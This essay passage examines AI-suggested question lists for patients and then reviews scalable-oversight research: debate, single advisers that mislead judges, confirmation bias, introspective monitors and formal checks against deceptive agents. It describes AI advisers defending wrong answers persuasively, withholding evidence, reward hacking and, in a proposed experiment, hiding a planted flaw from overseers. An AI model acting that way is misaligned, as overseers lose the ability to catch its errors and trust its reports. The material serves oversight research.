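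An assistant that encourages questioning can also become pushy. Taylor and colleagues cite the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, as saying that most patients prefer to share in decisions, which leaves some who don't. A man who understands his options and asks the surgeon to choose has still decided whom to trust and why. An assistant that keeps urging him to participate would replace his idea of autonomy with its developer's.

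### Does whoever picks the questions steer the inquiry?

Help with questioning can influence what a person asks, and this is hard to avoid because someone has to choose which questions to suggest. Taylor and colleagues collected more than 300 questions from public lists of things to ask a surgeon and cut them to 11. They kept questions about whether to have surgery, what to expect if it goes well and what happens if it goes wrong. Someone had to decide that the other questions were redundant or irrelevant, and a different group might have kept more about cost or the surgeon's experience.

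Even without the list, the man would be influenced by his own fears and by the surgeon's description of the operation as a repair. The choice is between different influences, some of which are much easier to inspect than others.

Taylor and colleagues' list has known authors, who met patients and relatives regularly for ten months while designing it. Everyone gets the same brochure, so a critic can read it and point out what is missing. An AI assistant may write a different list for every user. If it leaves out the option of no surgery for one patient in five, nobody notices the pattern, because each of those patients sees only their own reasonable-looking list.

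Omissions are also harder to catch than errors. If the assistant had told the man that everyone with an aneurysm dies within a year, the surgeon would probably have corrected the claim when he mentioned it. If the assistant leaves out a question, she has nothing to correct. This is a disadvantage of helping people ask questions compared with giving them answers, and a hospital that earns money from operations could exploit it without lying.

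Developers can partly fix this by auditing their assistants. They could generate 500 lists for the same patient, count how many include the option of no treatment, and then change details such as age or insurance to see whether the share changes. The man could also finish by asking the surgeon what else he should have asked. That gives her some influence over his questions, but she and the assistant will probably overlook different ones.

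In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI forbids models to pursue an agenda of their own by steering users. It says that selective emphasis and leaving out some viewpoints can count as steering. That would cover an assistant that deliberately hid the alternative to surgery. It is less clear that it covers one that left it out by mistake, which is probably more common and just as bad for the patient.

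### Is it paternalistic to hold back an answer?

Suppose a man considering an operation asks an assistant what usually happens to people who don't have it. If the assistant has good general figures but replies only that this is a great question for his surgeon, it fails to respect his autonomy, because it treats him as unable to handle information he asked for.

The objection doesn't apply to the man's own risk, which the assistant can't determine without the scan. But the assistant should explain that this is why it is referring him to the surgeon, because if he thinks it is withholding an answer, he may turn to a chatbot that will guess.

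The assistant should let the man choose because, unlike a tutor's pupil, he hasn't come to learn. It could offer the questions first and mention that it can also explain the general risks. If he can get the answer by asking once more, he loses very little freedom.

Answers can also make his questions better. If he knows roughly how often aneurysms of his size burst, he can ask why the surgeon's estimate for him differs. On Goldman's account, this gives him one more way to judge her. An assistant that withheld such facts to protect his independence would leave him more dependent on her word.

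### Can asking for questions become a dependence?

The man could get used to asking the assistant what to ask, first about the aneurysm, then about his pension and his daughter's divorce. This could be a deeper dependence than relying on it for answers, in that he may stop noticing what else there is to wonder about. Someone who relies on an assistant for answers may at least wonder whether they are true.

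Hardwig would presumably reply that dependence alone is not a defect, since nobody can be competent at everything. Someone who will have one major operation in their life has little reason to learn to prepare for it without the assistant, but someone with a chronic illness who sees specialists every month has much more to gain from learning this, especially if the assistant is sometimes unavailable or wrong.

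Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn how to write it. It compares appropriate trust in AI to trust in a good doctor or an encyclopedia, where the source has to be reliable and the trust has to be sensitive to that reliability. This is sensible, but it describes what Anthropic wants, not how users actually come to rely on Claude.

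It is unusually hard to keep trust in a source of questions sensitive in this way. The man can learn that an answer was wrong when events contradict it, but he may never find out that a question was missing. If the operation goes well, he will probably think the list was excellent. If he occasionally wrote his own questions before looking at the assistant's, he could compare the two lists, and he might stay in practice.

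### Do people ask better questions later, without help?

Much of the case for question support rests on claims that researchers could test, though philosophers may disagree about whether borrowed questions count as autonomous. One claim is that patients use the answers to their questions to judge how far to trust their doctors. Another is that failing to ask a question changes what people decide. The most important is that people who get help go on to ask better questions on their own.

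The trials of question lists in medicine mostly measured visits that patients had just been helped to prepare for. They can't show whether those patients asked better questions a year later, about something else, without a list. In some learning experiments, people who had used AI did worse once they no longer had it, but those experiments tested mathematics and programming, not questioning.

A trial could randomly assign people facing a medical decision to get no list of questions, a list alone, a list with reasons for asking each question, or feedback on questions they had already written. Six months later, everyone would prepare without help for an unrelated decision, such as whether to have knee surgery. Assessors who didn't know which group each person was in would check whether that person thought to ask what happens without treatment, along with a few other questions that experts had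 agreed on beforehand.

About 140 people per group would be enough to detect a difference if 20% of one group and 35% of the other asked about going without treatment. A bare list of questions might do no better than no list, or even worse if people had come to expect one. It would still help the man with the aneurysm, who needs the right question at next week's appointment whether or not he ever learns to write it himself, but it wouldn't have made him any more independent in his next decision.

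## Could better questioning help people oversee AI systems that know more than they do?

Questioning an AI system can help people oversee it, but it has worked poorly when they can question only one system and that system is wrong. In two experiments, people who could question a single mistaken AI adviser reached the right answer about 37% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People did better when a second AI argued the other side. In the closest thing to a trial of a question prompt list for overseers, the list made no difference, perhaps because the model under test had written it.

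Suppose an AI system has written 40,000 lines of software to run a hospital's blood bank, and an engineer has to decide whether to use it. She couldn't have written the program herself, and reading it would take months. She can run tests, but the AI wrote most of those too. Scalable oversight is meant to solve this problem. The problem also arises in training, because developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers. If raters can't tell a right answer from a persuasive wrong one, training will reward models for being persuasive.

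The engineer can ask the AI about its work, such as what happens if two wards request the last bag of a rare blood type at the same moment. A good answer would point her to the lines that handle this case so that she could test them, but a false answer might sound equally good.

### Questioning an unreliable chatbot

To study this problem, researchers need tasks where somebody knows the truth but the overseers don't. One approach, called sandwiching, uses a model that does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and the researchers then score those answers against the experts' answers.

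In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simple version with an Anthropic chatbot. One group answered 100 exam questions on subjects from high-school to professional level. Another answered 100 questions about long stories, with five minutes for each, too little time to read the story. Participants could ask the chatbot whatever they liked.

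| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People questioning the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The participants worked out some sensible tactics. They asked the model for individual facts before asking for the answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence their thinking. They asked about each option in a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between, to see whether the answers contradicted each other. For the stories, they asked for a quotation and then looked it up in the text.

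These results come from only eight people. Bowman and colleagues excluded two others, the best performer in each group, because those two did better alone than the model did. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which real overseers wouldn't.

It is unclear how much the tactics helped. Each exam question had four options, so someone who scores 57.2% alone might know 42.9% of the answers and guess the rest. Suppose this person answers the questions they know and copies the model on the others. Asked directly, the model was also right 57.2% of the time, so the person would score

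0.429 + 0.571 × 0.572 ≈ 0.756,

almost exactly the 75.4% that people scored with the model. The close match is partly luck. The calculation assumes that people can tell which answers they know, and that the model does as well on the questions they find hard as on the rest. But it shows that people could have got this result without any skill at questioning.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* (2025). Consistent with this explanation, they found that participants were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly when they had more than one exchange with the model. People may ask more about harder questions, so this doesn't show that further questioning made their answers worse. But if the gain came from combining two sets of knowledge, it will shrink as models come to know everything their overseers know.

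### When the only adviser is wrong

Recchia and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on subjects that few people know anything about: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave 192 people four questions each, all with two possible answers. GPT-3.5's direct answer was right on exactly three of the four. Participants received Bowman's tactics as guidelines and spent about seven minutes on each question.

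Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model every time. When the model's direct answer was wrong, they got 72 of 192 questions right, or 37.5%. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model simply gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people got it to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. Skilful questioning therefore caught at most about a fifth of the model's wrong answers.

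Questioning also led people to reject the model's answer in some cases when it was right. To average 71% overall, people must have been right on about 82% of the questions that the model got right, so they rejected about 18% of its correct answers. Since correct answers were three times as common as wrong ones, people lost more by rejecting correct answers than they gained by catching mistakes.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found almost the same thing with claims about COVID-19. Half of their 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. In some sessions, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for a randomly chosen side, true or false, and the judge could ask it questions. The judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser argued for the right answer, and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the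 wrong one. The judges seem to have mostly followed the adviser, regardless of what they asked.

In other sessions, two AI advisers argued opposite sides and the judge could question both. This format, called debate, raised accuracy from 63% to 70%. Judges could ask questions in both formats, so the gain presumably came from hearing an opposing adviser.

### Why asking doesn't bring out the evidence

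Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) offer a possible explanation in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their 21 human judges answered questions about stories that only the AI advisers could read. The advisers could quote from the stories, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a single adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 88% when advisers debated each other.

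Some judges could question the debaters after each round, while others only read a finished debate. The two groups were equally accurate. Khan and colleagues call this surprising, because judges who can ask questions can steer the debate towards whatever they are least sure of.

They also read the transcripts of every wrong verdict. With a single adviser, 74% of the mistakes happened at least partly because the judge couldn't get the key evidence from an adviser defending the wrong answer. Judges tried asking for it, but when an adviser produces no evidence against its own position, the judge can't tell whether there is none or the adviser is hiding it. An opposing adviser has a reason to bring up that evidence without being asked.

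People can mislead a questioner in the same way. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports an earlier experiment in which dishonest human advisers deceived their judges 40% of the time. Judges scored 84% with human debaters and 74% with a single human adviser. With AI, they scored about the same in both formats (78% with debaters and 80% with a single adviser), partly because the models of the time were bad at defending wrong answers. The two formats are unlikely to stay equal. When Khan and colleagues selected for more persuasive arguments, AI judges became less accurate with a single adviser and more accurate with debaters.

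It is unclear whether longer questioning would help. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used AI judges on nine sets of questions, and the judges could question only the single adviser. Cutting the session from three rounds to one made no significant difference, but Khan and colleagues' AI judges improved with more rounds of questioning. When the adviser in Kenton's study chose its own side, judges found it about equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong.

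Debate also has limits. Kenton and colleagues found that it beat a single adviser on all nine sets. But compared with a judge answering alone, it helped little or not at all unless the debaters could read a text the judge couldn't see. The engineer's difficulty is only partly similar, since she can open every file but can't understand them all.

Newer models have produced broadly similar results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% with debate and stayed about the same with a single adviser (51% before, 49% after). The debate group started below the level of random guessing, which left it more room to improve, and the difference between the two groups' final scores could easily be due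 to chance. Results with AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

Developers may benefit from debate even if individual judges gain little. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that training models through debate made them less likely to exploit an AI judge's scoring mistakes. However, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research comparing several oversight methods, all of which succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

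### A question list written by the model under test

Recchia and colleagues' second experiment came close to giving overseers a question prompt list. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, in the same difficult subjects. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also got a list of about six questions to look up, which GPT-4 had written and ranked by priority. For a translation into Lojban, for example, the list included looking up the exact meaning of the two words that differed between the options.

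People with the list scored 73% and people without it scored 74%. The trial was precise enough that an average benefit above about one percentage point is unlikely. In the first wave of participants, the list group did slightly but significantly worse. In the second wave, when people earned a bonus for each right answer, the difference disappeared.

The questions were part of the problem. Experts thought that only about 40% of them, and only half of those marked high priority, would lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction. Every list for a wrong answer contained at least one useful question, but participants had no way of knowing which questions were useful.

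People also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and confirming each one makes the whole answer seem more credible. Ten other people researched the questions without AI help and scored 73%. Two of them beat all 106 participants in the main trial, though two others did worse than almost everyone.

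This result is discouraging, but the questions came from the same model as the answer, and a model that has missed a problem in its own answer is likely to miss it again when it suggests what to check. GPT-4 is also an old model. Participants had already seen its answer when they read the questions, so they were looking for reasons to accept or reject it instead of working out their own.

Other forms of help have worked better. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people who check facts in AI outputs at Google DeepMind and found that an AI assistant made them more accurate. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. A good question list might have the same advantage, since it also leaves the verdict to the person, but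 only if that person can find the evidence.

### How an AI under oversight differs from a doctor

The medical trials can't settle the matter, because a patient and an overseer are in very different positions:

| | Patient asking a doctor | Overseer asking an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source cooperate? | Usually | Perhaps not, if training rewarded it for winning approval |
| Who is accountable for a false answer? | The doctor, who can lose a licence | At most the developer, and often much later |
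| Who wrote the questions? | Researchers, patients and other clinicians | Possibly the AI itself |
| Who can give a better-informed second opinion? | Another specialist | Possibly nobody |

The New York oncologists responded to nearly every topic that patients raised, so the difficulty was getting patients to raise them. The engineer, by contrast, can ask an AI 200 questions in an afternoon and get a fluent answer to each, but she still won't know which answers are true.

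For the same reason, the findings on endorsement apply poorly to overseeing AI. They were weak, and they depended on doctors who wanted to answer. In the trial of proactive doctors, patients whose doctor went through the list seemed to remember more and worry less, but these effects are good only if the doctor told the truth. An overseer who remembers a false explanation and is reassured by it is worse off than one who has forgotten it. An AI can also easily invite questions, whether or not it will answer them honestly.

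An AI's answers can influence what the overseer asks next, too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats this as a mathematical problem. In computer science, an interactive proof is a conversation in which a weak verifier tests the claims of a more powerful prover. Suppose that each question exposes a false claim half the time. If five questions are independent, the claim survives all of them with probability

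0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03.

But if the first answer leads the person to spend the other four questions on sound parts of the work, the false claim goes undetected half the time, as if they had asked only once. The guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* therefore require a limit on how often a check passes a false claim, whatever the model has said so far. They also allow for the overseer making mistakes when carrying out a check.

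Training that rewards a model for truthful answers about itself would be the nearest equivalent to a doctor's willingness to answer. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) warns that asking an assistant follow-up questions about its actions is unreliable, because developers generally don't train models to report their own misbehaviour. The researchers added a separate "observer" role to a model and rewarded the observer when its answers about the assistant matched what the assistant did.

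On five tests it hadn't trained on, the observer's average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.828 for an outside monitor reading the transcripts. AUROC is roughly the chance of rating a random case of bad behaviour as more suspicious than a random case of good behaviour, so guessing would give 0.5. This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to question models, but developers can reward only the answers they can verify, and overseers most need help with the answers developers can't verify.

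### When something else can do the checking

People don't need to rely on questioning where an independent checker exists. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Nobody could have cross-examined Claude about all 17 million lines, but the proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

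An argument's eloquence doesn't affect whether a proof checker accepts it. People still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they wanted proved, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof, and mathematicians can read it without help from the AI.

Formal checks can also help detect some kinds of deception. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested ways to catch AI agents behaving deceptively. Larger agents produced more convincing fakes, which fooled ordinary AI judges, and having those judges reason step by step didn't reliably help. With formal verification, even a judge with 7 billion parameters could accurately assess agents ten times its size.

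The engineer could use this approach for part of her problem by demanding a proof that the software never assigns a patient an incompatible blood type. Somebody would first have to define "incompatible" precisely, and the proof wouldn't cover requirements nobody had thought to write down. A list of questions might be useful at that stage, because blood-bank staff could answer them without understanding the code.

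### Giving outsiders the right to ask

Proof checkers can't establish whether a model would misbehave when the stakes are high, but institutions can give outsiders the right to ask such questions. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compares them to resident bank examiners. Under the arrangement, it can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports.

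This restores some of what a patient has with a doctor. The outsiders can presumably question Anthropic's staff as well as its models, and they don't depend on a model to suggest what to ask.

A review that METR published the same month, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, shows the limits. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk.

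METR had seen examples that were left out of the public version, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who could read only the public version would have had no reason to ask about those examples. Even with them, METR could offer only a best guess about the overall risk.

### An experiment with planted errors

Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether a better question list helps overseers. The main change from Recchia and colleagues' trial would be to get the list from an independent model, preferably another company's.

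Different models notice different things. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern, with 72% for the best model and 83% for all models combined. The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. An independent model might therefore leave the same gaps in a question list, so the list should also include a few standing questions, such as which analyses the author tried and left out.

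The overseers would review AI-written data analyses. They would have access to the data and code, and could question the model that wrote the analyses. Researchers would plant one flaw in half of the analyses, and half of those flaws would be omissions. To check that the flaws were fair, the researchers could copy the procedure in *Tampered ML* (2026), where reviewers compare the original and altered versions side by side, choose the sounder one, and then judge whether the flaw is real and matters.

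Each overseer would be randomly assigned to one of four groups:

1. No list.
2. A list from the model that wrote the analysis.
3. A list from an independent model.
4. The independent model's own verdict, with its reasons.

The fourth group is necessary because a model that can write good questions about an analysis may also be able to find the flaw itself. If people do better with its verdict than with its questions, the questions are unnecessary.

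Researchers would count how many planted flaws people found and how many sound analyses they wrongly rejected. *EduPanel* (2026) used similar scoring in a small study. Twelve experts rated teaching videos, then saw an AI's ratings. The researchers had deliberately made some of the AI's ratings wrong and left others unaltered so they could also count false alarms.

Suppose people find 40% of the flaws without a list and 55% with an independent list. If each person reviews eight analyses, four of them flawed, and results from the same person are moderately correlated, researchers would need about 70 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At half an hour per analysis, the four groups would take about 1,100 hours. The human judges in Khan and colleagues' study spent over a thousand hours, so a study of this size is feasible.

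The researchers should also vary how the questioned model behaves. In half of the sessions, it would answer as usual. In the other half, the researchers would tell it where the flaw was and instruct it to hide it. If a list helped only when the model answered as usual, the engineer could use it to look for unintentional mistakes in the blood-bank software, but she would need another protection against deliberate ones.
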